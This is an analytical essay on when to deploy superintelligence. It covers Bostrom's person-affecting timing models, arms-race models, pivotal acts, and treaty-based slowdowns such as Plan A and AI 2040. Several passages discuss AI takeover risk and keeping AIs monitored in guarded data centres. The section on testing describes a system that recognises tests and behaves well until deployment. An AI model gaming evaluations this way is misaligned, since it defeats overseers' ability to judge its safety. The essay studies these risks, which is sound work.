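Even if humanity keeps control, some futures may be much better than others. Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that Maxipok makes sense as an overriding goal only if nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. They call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it.

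They give the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also entrench authoritarian rule and permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. The expected value of the future would be 95% of what it could be with this government and 99% without it, but someone following maxipok would still choose the government.

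MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good society would gradually improve until it was close to the best possible. They reply that an immortal dictator might never care about what is good, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind. Another is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But they find it implausible that badness has a limit too, so futures could still range from good to appalling. A third is that the best uses of resources might be over a thousand times better than ordinary ones, leaving every other future with almost no value by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space, so the future could have anything from none to all of its potential value, depending on how much territory went to groups that used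 it well.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that such differences could last. An AI enforcing a constitution could store copies of itself and check them for changes in its goals. Star systems may be easy to defend because they are so far apart, so whoever settled them first could keep them. They think civilisation is at least as likely to become locked into some lasting arrangement this century as to go extinct.

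The best time to deploy also depends on how governments enforce a delay, because enforcement could shape the future after the delay ends. If a 30-year wait required a world government that reduced the future's value by 5%, the expected value would fall from 96.1% to 91.3%. That is still much better than the 80% from immediate deployment, but less than the 93.7% from a 14-year wait without such a government. Delay could also improve the future. If an extra year of public debate about how to use AI raised the future's value by 0.1%, it would cancel out a background hazard of 0.1%.

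Commenters on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, object that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so showing that it sometimes gives the wrong answer doesn't refute it. One suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting arrangements that lead away from the best futures would destroy over 90% of those futures' value. Such arrangements would count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of Maxipok. Another argues that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would average out, so the main thing would be to survive until then.

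These replies make Maxipok more plausible as a guide, but they don't justify following it in the world-government case, where the loss is 5% rather than 90%. The same comments also defend it on the more practical ground that survival is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last for ever. A treaty to delay superintelligence would probably have to aim only at survival, even if the governments signing it cared about more than that.

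## When to deploy if only people alive today count

Someone who cares only about people alive today has a much stronger reason to hurry, because an aligned superintelligence might save many of them from ageing and disease. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom calculates how much risk such a person should accept for the chance of this benefit. He sets aside exotic possibilities such as digital minds and aliens, and begins with a choice between deploying at once and never deploying.

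### The break-even risk

The average person alive today can expect to live about another 40 years. Bostrom assumes that aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at a healthy 20-year-old's, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If deployment has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

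At 97%, deploying and never deploying both give people 40 more years on average. Someone who wanted only the longest expected life would be indifferent, so 97% is a break-even point, not a recommendation. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

People could also wait, which at such a high risk would usually be far better than either option. At a 97% risk, deploying now gives an average of 42 years. If safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year, waiting 16 years and then deploying would give an average of about 770 years.

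The break-even risk also depends on how good success would be and how bad failure would be. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. Some critics worry about failures worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the break-even risk would be 49%. But a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

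### Adding safety progress

Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before deployment and m₁ the chance after a successful one. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or 0.07%. As in Binder's model of long-run survival, the transition risk starts at r₀ and falls at rate α. The average number of years a person can expect from waiting T years is then

E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − r₀e^(−αT))/m₁.

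The first term counts the years people live during the wait. The second counts the years after deployment, which only those who survive both the wait and the transition enjoy. Life expectancy is highest when the transition risk has fallen to

r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + α).

With α at 10%, the gain and loss from waiting are equal when the risk is 19.4%. Suppose the risk is 20% and people consider waiting one more year. Safety work would cut the risk by two percentage points, worth 28 years of life to the average person, who would also live through the year itself. But 2.5% of people would die during the year and lose an 80% chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 28 years across the population. Waiting is therefore still very slightly better.

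The appendix to Bostrom's paper expresses the same condition as a waiting time, ln(r₀/r*)/α. He measures progress as the fraction of risk removed each year, so his 10% corresponds to an α of 10.5%, which lowers the threshold to 18.6%. The version of the paper posted on a forum lists the resulting waits, but the entry for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year appears to be a mistake. It is 14.3 years, whereas his formula gives about 31.

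The threshold for long-run survival was λ/(λ + α). Because m₁ is so small, Bostrom's threshold has almost the same form, but with ordinary mortality in place of the background hazard. This substitution explains most of the disagreement between the two standards. In the table, the initial transition risk is 20% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year.

| Safety progress per year (α) | Acceptable risk for people alive today | Best wait for them | Acceptable risk for long-run survival | Best wait for survival |
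|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 9.1% | 79 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 2.0% | 46 years |
| 10% | 19% | 3 months | 1.0% | 30 years |
| 20% | 11% | 3 years | 0.5% | 18 years |

If the initial risk were 50% and α were 10%, the best wait would be 9 years for people alive today and 39 years for long-run survival. So a high enough risk justifies a substantial delay even on the person-affecting view.

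### The death rate people actually face

The 2.5% death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 0.76% of the world's population, or 62 million people, now die each year. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads the deaths evenly over the coming decades, although most will happen later, as today's population grows old.

The loss from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. At a transition risk of 20%, a death rate of 0.76% lowers the average loss from 28 years of life to 8.5, while the gain from safety work stays the same. The acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait rises from 3 months to around 11 years. The actual best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

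The correction undermines the case for deploying immediately at a risk near 20%. It still leaves a disagreement with the survival standard, because 0.76% is several times any plausible background hazard.

### Distant years, better years and extra years

Many people care less about distant benefits, which economists represent with a yearly discount rate, ρ. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years counts as 18. The longer life expectancy is then worth less than twice the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is to deploy now or never, the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%, so the 97% figure depends heavily on giving full weight to years many centuries away.

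Superintelligence might also make life better. Let A be the discounted value of life without superintelligence and C its discounted value after success. The threshold then becomes

r* = (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + α) × (1 − A/C).

Discounting raises the first factor, because impatient people dislike waiting for a better life, but lowers the second, because it shrinks the value of a long life. If life would be no better after deployment, the second effect is larger, and with α at 10% a discount rate of 3% lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 16%. If life would be twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 26%. Larger improvements make less and less difference. Even an infinitely good life would raise the acceptable risk only to 35%, because people would still want to improve their chance of reaching it.

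Finally, a tenth extra year may be worth more to someone than a thousandth. Bostrom models this by making the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years proportional to x^0.74, an exponent he takes from research on how people value their health. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so most people would sensibly refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

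The next table shows how each change affects the best wait in Bostrom's results. Each of the last two rows also includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, 10% yearly progress | 50% risk, 10% yearly progress | 50% risk, 1% yearly progress | 80% risk, 1% yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
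| Life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

The changes move the deployment date by only a few years if safety improves by 10% a year, but they can move it by decades if safety improves by 1% a year. For people alive today, waiting 76 years is close to never deploying, because at a death rate of 2.5% a year about 85% of them would die first.

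The exponent of 0.74 may also understate how much people dislike risk. Someone who valued years this way would refuse the coin flip but accept a 39% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Many people would probably refuse that too. The health research covers ordinary lifespans and treatments, so it gives little guidance on gambles for a thousand years of life.

### Wealth and longer life

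The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also reduces mortality, the planner should accept a much higher total risk.

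Suppose a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, and AI would make everyone a thousand times richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), people should accept a risk of death of up to 58% for this. If the value of consumption levels off faster (a curvature of 2 in economists' usual formula), they should accept at most 17%, and even greater wealth would hardly raise that limit.

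A rich person gains little from more wealth, but another year of comfortable life is worth about as much as the year before. In the second case, doubling life expectancy as well as wealth would raise the acceptable risk from 17% to 58%.

Jones's model applies diminishing returns to how much people consume, while Bostrom's applies them to how many good years they get. People could value extra wealth very little and still accept large risks to live longer. So people who want AI mainly for economic growth have a weaker case for taking risks than those who want it to cure ageing.

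### A short pause once the system exists

All these calculations assume that developers could deploy superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. A more elaborate model from Bostrom adds a pause between building the system and deploying it, during which researchers could test the real system and use it in their work. He expects their progress to be fastest at first and to slow as they run out of easy problems.

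He divides the pause into stages. In one version, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years would cut a 50% risk to about 26%, and the following five years would cut it only to about 20%.

With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and diminishing value of extra years, Bostrom finds that the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. If the system existed now and its initial risk were 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If the system were ten years away and safety improved by 5% a year until then, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a risk of 20% today and 1.3 years for a risk of 50% to 99% today.

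The same two waiting times recur because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. If we ignore the diminishing value of extra years, waiting longer is worthwhile when the risk is above about 3% in the first stage, 12% in the second and 37% in the third. A risk that is too high to accept during rapid research can therefore become acceptable as soon as research slows, even though the system is only slightly safer. The case for pausing once the system is finished is fairly strong if researchers would learn much more from it. The figure of 1.3 years is mostly an assumption about how long that rapid learning would last.

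Bostrom then lets people choose how quickly to build the system as well as how long to pause. Suppose it would normally take 20 years, safety would improve by 10% a year in the meantime, and the initial risk is 50%. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system at once, if that were possible, and deploy it about four years later.

This result depends on his model's assumption that the first stage of the pause is just as productive whether researchers have spent 20 years preparing for it or none. If they needed that time to develop theories and tests, or to train enough people, reaching the pause early would waste much of its benefit.

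### Letting the tests decide

Developers would not know the true risk when they finished the system, so Bostrom considers a version in which the risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Developers run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test.

Before any test, the average risk is 50%. If developers tested the system before doing any safety work, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. But a single test does little to distinguish between moderate risks, since a system passes 90% of the time if its risk is 10% and 80% if its risk is 20%.

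The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to deploy, instead of fixing a date in advance. If the system existed now and progress followed the stages above, Bostrom finds that developers would wait an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk were 1%, and 8.9 years if it were 99%. Compared with the best fixed date, testing would lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at deployment from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the third stage were 10% a year instead of 5%, testing would shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk.

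These gains depend on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well until deployment would pass them all, and each pass would make developers more confident for no good reason. Testing also helps only if developers are willing to delay deployment when the results are bad.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The best deployment date differs among people alive today. With α at 10% and no discounting, someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying, perhaps because of old age or serious illness, should accept a transition risk of up to 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after deployment, so they should accept no transition risk. The risk they should accept stays low until their death rate begins to climb in middle age. A purely selfish young person might therefore want to wait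 for decades, much like someone concerned with humanity's long-run survival.

Poorer people may also have more to gain. With a 3% discount rate, someone whose life would become ten times as good should accept a risk of up to 34%, compared with 26% if it would become twice as good. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. He thinks policy should favour an earlier date if it gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarian moral theories do.

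This argument works only if the poor and the old receive the treatments. People who would never get them face the same chance of extinction for a much smaller benefit, or perhaps none. Bostrom does not address which countries and individuals would gain most.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 years, so that dying before then is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view would favour the young and justify a longer wait, since the old would already have had their share. He rejects it, arguing that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would trade a month at most. The study is good evidence that very old people still want to live, but weak evidence on whether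 a person's 900th year would matter as much as their 90th.

Those in charge might also keep postponing deployment. If they are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group could prefer to leave the risk of deploying to the next.

### What people want besides long lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper measures people's interests by their well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. They might be wrong about their own interests, but he sees overriding them on that ground as an unattractive kind of paternalism.

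He also notes that Bostrom's results sometimes favour immediate deployment at a 95% risk. This is correct for the basic model only if safety research makes no progress. With progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 17 years.

Bostrom accepts that caring about one's children favours a later date, because they have more years to lose, but replies that people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait. He thinks the two concerns roughly cancel out. That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out grandchildren not yet conceived. Many people would consider it a terrible loss if their family died out, even if they themselves had lived as long as they wanted.

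Bostrom also accepts that people may not want the world to end, but says this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he might never write. Even a fairly small concern for the future is enough to change the answer. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, then with an initial risk of 20% and α at 10%, they could wait almost 11 years instead of 3 months, and the risk at deployment would fall from 19% to 7%.

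It is unclear whether people care that much. One participant in the forum discussion doubts it, citing falling birth rates, weak action on climate change, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replies that people do care strongly about humanity's future, even if inconsistently. Both could be right, because someone can care deeply about the future and still put their own family first.

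Häggström suspects that Bostrom could disown his conclusions when criticized by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Others made the same complaint on the forum, where Bostrom agreed that people would plausibly quote the paper misleadingly. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible one. Exploring a single moral view is normal in philosophy, and his *Astronomical Waste* did the same for the opposite view. Still, a policymaker who knew only the 97% figure would badly misunderstand what he had shown.

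### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

A commenter raises a harsher objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of catastrophe to mean the expected fraction of people who die. The commenter proposes a deal that would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. The break-even calculation treats this the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet nearly everyone would find the deal monstrous. If future generations matter even slightly, the original gamble looks even worse than the deal, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

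The objection also applies to lower risks. If the initial risk is 50% and safety improves by 5% a year, the best time to deploy in Bostrom's basic model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. The equivalent deal would kill almost a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

Bostrom answered that he had never claimed a 97% risk was acceptable, and that his later models include considerations missing from the first. He also thought that killing people might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results were the same. The deal would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which people who care about equality may dislike more than a risk everyone shares.

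The two cases do differ on equality. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less convincing for the people who make the decision. A company that knowingly deployed a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone would be doing much more than letting technology advance, because it would be imposing that risk on others.

### Who may consent for everyone

Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent to deployment. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

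When a commenter objected that the surgery comparison gave the patient no say, Bostrom replied that analysing an operation can help a patient choose without taking the choice away. He added that the processes that decide the matter in practice will probably not be the most legitimate ones, so people may want to know which way to influence them.

That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a higher average life expectancy is not a substitute for consent. Deploying early could raise the average by giving elderly people hundreds of extra years each, while making healthy young people worse off. A surgeon could not justify operating on an unwilling patient by showing that the same operation would help someone else. Even a majority vote would not fully solve this, because those who voted against deployment would face the same risk of death.

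### Longer lives without superintelligence

If ordinary medicine slowed ageing, people alive today would lose much less by waiting. Halving the 2.5% death rate would lower the acceptable risk from 19% to 10%, and with an initial risk of 20%, the best wait would rise from 3 months to 6.5 years. Cutting the death rate tenfold would lower the acceptable risk to 1.7% and raise the best wait to 24 years, close to the 30 years that is best for long-run survival. If medicine extended lifespan as much as Bostrom expects superintelligence to, the only remaining reason to take the risk would be a better quality of life.

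People might prefer to delay superintelligence even before the treatments exist. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then choose to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them could expect to be alive when it came.

Bostrom's model with a pause gives less dramatic results. For a system that exists now with a 50% risk, he finds that the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality fell at once to the level he expects after deployment. At a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be about 15 years. Discounting and the hope of a better life would still give people reasons to deploy, and by then safety research would have slowed.

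One critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such medical breakthroughs are. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but he gave no probability. He said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Another critic suggested preserving people's brains at death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought existing methods had at least some chance of working, but pointed out that hardly anyone uses them.

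The missing probability matters most for younger people. A 30-year-old could wait several decades for a medical breakthrough, whereas a 90-year-old would probably need one within a few years. Bostrom expects clinical trials and slow distribution to prevent any large fall in mortality in the near term, even if AI soon becomes much better at medical research.

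## How rivals shorten the time available and how long a slowdown can last

The timing models described so far have a single decision-maker who can choose any date to deploy. In practice, several companies in more than one country are trying to build superintelligence, and whoever deploys it first exposes everyone to the risk.

Suppose a company could deploy today at a 20% risk of catastrophe, and another year of safety work would cut that to 18.1%. Without rivals, it should wait. But if it thinks a careless rival would deploy at a 40% risk, waiting increases the total risk whenever the rival has more than about a 9% chance of deploying within the year. The rival can reason in the same way. Both companies might have systems with a true risk of 30%, but if each trusts its own work too much and the other's too little, each would rush to deploy first in the belief that this is safer.

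### How a race uses up safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the standard model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each company has an ability c, which measures how quickly it could build powerful AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The company with the highest score wins, and avoids disaster with probability s.

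Companies also differ in how much they mind losing. Their enmity, e, is 0 if they would be just as happy for a rival to succeed safely, and 1 if they consider that as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, the winner's level of safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer a 30% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake it only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could keep its safety level at 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%.

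More competitors make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer together. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two companies and 83% with five. With two companies, each has only a 17% chance of winning safely, but each would have a 50% chance if both took every precaution. So even companies that care only about winning would gain from an agreement they could trust.

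Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can grow when companies know more about each other's abilities. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game with no real disaster at stake is weak evidence about how executives or generals would act, but it suggests that people take extra risks to catch up.

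### Why one company's restraint achieves little

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might shorten takeoff. In his model, three companies take AI from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. Each must decide whether another month of delay is worthwhile, given how much it would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together). Delay is worthwhile only if the reduction is larger than

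Nρ + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies and ρ is their discount rate, 0.25% a month. The first part is 0.75% because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so the reduction has to be three times as large for the company to accept a delay. The second part comes from the incentive to win. A prize for commercial leadership makes up half the industry's value (π = 0.5), and κ, set at 0.075 a month, measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning it. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies those odds by 2.5. This part adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept another month of delay for any reduction above 0.25%.

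| Situation in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| All three follow the best rule that delays them by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| All three follow the best rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company slows down as much as the best unlimited rule would require, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every company. The company's rivals keep racing, though they slow down a little, cutting the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%.

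The table's first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that companies in the model would race at that speed, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the best rule would cut it to about 4%. If that chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed race. The comparison between one company's restraint and a rule for everyone is more useful than the levels of risk.

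Gan also uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In the model, if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, partly because companies would respond by racing faster.

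Open publication would do more. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the best common rule. The finding that information makes races more dangerous applies when a company learns only that it is behind, which gives it a reason to take risks. With open publication, the company also receives the leader's methods, so it has already caught up. In practice, publication would work less well because companies could delay it or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read it too.

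### Whether governments have to race

People often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing increases the risks to the country that races, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than that country's leaders expect, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

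The disagreement depends partly on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 1, shared control at 0.6 and catastrophe at 0. If a joint slowdown carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 0.57. Racing while the rival holds back is worth 0.8 if racing carries a 20% risk, but less than 0.57 if the risk is above 43%. A government that put the risk above 43% would want to slow down as long as the other side did too. The two could still end up racing, because neither would want to be the only one to stop.

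Inspections could solve that problem, but the race makes them harder to arrange. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the two countries to work together on safety research. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Few of these projects could compete with the leaders today, but a long slowdown would give some of them time to catch up.

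### Using the first AI to stop the others

A leading developer might instead try to end the race by force. Yudkowsky calls using an early AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one a "pivotal act". His example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He gives this example to show how much power would be needed, not as a proposal.

The idea appeals to people who expect rivals to catch up soon, but Yudkowsky himself doubts that any AI could be weak enough to be safe without being aligned and yet strong enough to stop everyone else. The developer would therefore have to solve much of the alignment problem before acting, with rivals close behind. It would also have to judge for itself whether it had succeeded. If it wrongly concluded that it had, it would give a misaligned AI the means to take over.

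Other countries would see the destruction of their computing infrastructure as an attack, and some of them have nuclear weapons. A government that knew of such a plan would have good reason to speed up or hide its own AI projects, or to strike first. If the plan worked, one company or country would hold a decisive strategic advantage, which could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

Charbel-Raphaël thinks a research programme that the British funding agency ARIA has backed with $74 million over four years could eventually allow a "somewhat ethical/democratic" pivotal act, but will probably not finish in time. A treaty could achieve the same end without an AI powerful enough to enforce it, if governments could agree to one.

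### How much time different plans provide

Lead time is how long the leading developer could pause development before a rival catches up. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time people might have for safety work, depending on how much political support it has.

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow takeoff.
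- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AI, perhaps before it is really ready.
- Under Plan D, there is almost no extra time. A small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk. He nevertheless thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

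Greenblatt later helped write the AI Futures Project's proposal for 2040, which keeps his letters for the plans but changes some of the definitions. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the proposal authors' published estimates. Greenblatt now puts the risk of takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. The next table gives Eli Lifland's estimates, which are higher, and the range of chances that five of the proposal's authors gave for each plan happening. Takeoff in the table runs from AI that automates programming to AI capable of taking over.

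| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of AI takeover (Lifland) | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages China's projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

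All five considered Plan D the most likely. Their estimates of the danger vary widely, even though they worked on the same document. Under Plan C, they put the risk of takeover at anywhere from 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo). *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* puts the leader 1 to 12 months ahead under Plan C and calls a takeover arguably the most likely outcome.

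A lead of a few months could matter more than it seems to if safety work is fast. If that work reduced a 20% risk at 10% a year, a lead of two to nine months would lower it only to between 19.7% and 18.6%. At 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for the first months after a system is finished, the same lead would lower it to between 17.8% and 11.8%. Plan C therefore depends on researchers learning very quickly from the finished system.

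### A slowdown by treaty

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a story about how Plan A might unfold, presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. The United States proposes a slowdown to China in 2029, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race. Larsen, who led the project, told Axios that the changes should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

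The deal doesn't require either government to trust the other. Both declare their computing power and pause the training of new models while inspectors fit monitoring devices in data centres. From 2030 companies can train more capable AI again, but they must publish their research, and regulators can stop them if they can't show that the AI is safe. AI reaches the level of top human experts by 2035. Developers hold it there for five years and use it for alignment research, then begin a careful move to superintelligence in 2040.

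This resembles Bostrom's advice to build a system quickly and pause before deploying it, except that developers pause at a capability level they hope they can still control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the safety case during those years rests mainly on keeping the AIs inside guarded data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them, though such controls would not contain a superintelligence.

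A slowdown of this kind would also harm people alive today much less than a complete halt, because in the story expert-level AI cures many diseases during the 2030s. This part of the plan is optimistic. The story has the US economy growing by about 50% in 2032, which the economic commentator James Pethokoukis compared to science fantasy.

### How long a deal might last

Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons why a slowdown can't go on indefinitely. First, treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted about three decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, a government could cheat. About 1.5% of the world's AI chips might escape detection, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Third, chips and algorithms would keep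 improving until somebody could train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. Fourth, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain possible throughout the slowdown.

Lifland puts the chance that a deal dissolves or becomes much less effective within five years at roughly 35–40%, and stresses that this is very uncertain. If the risk is constant, it is about 9–10% a year. The deal would then last about 10–12 years on average before either happened, and would have a 36–42% chance of lasting a decade.

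The real rate might change over time. A deal could become safer as inspectors gained experience and governments came to rely on it, or more fragile as leaders who had never agreed to it took office. Lifland also thinks outright collapse and serious weakening are about equally likely, so the rate of outright collapse would be only around 4% a year.

### Why a failed slowdown could be worse than none

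Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. Under Plan A, governments restrict new algorithms but let companies keep building data centres, on the theory that people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

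Published algorithms that regulators had banned would add to the danger, because anyone who broke the deal could start using them immediately.

The plan's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, by which time the cheater could have copied its best model elsewhere. Carrying out the threat would also badly damage both economies. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the economy.

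Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks, but here the same fear would discourage governments from enforcing the deal. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, but that would make a false alarm disastrous.

As an alternative, Forethought leans towards limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less computing power available if the deal failed, and governments could still build more data centres later if they needed to. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and the most efficient new systems may reason in ways people can't read.

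How much a collapse would add to the risk depends on how dangerous AI already was. Forethought notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly raise the risk. If the original risk were 10% because a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, the stockpile could raise it a lot.

### When a fragile pause is still worth having

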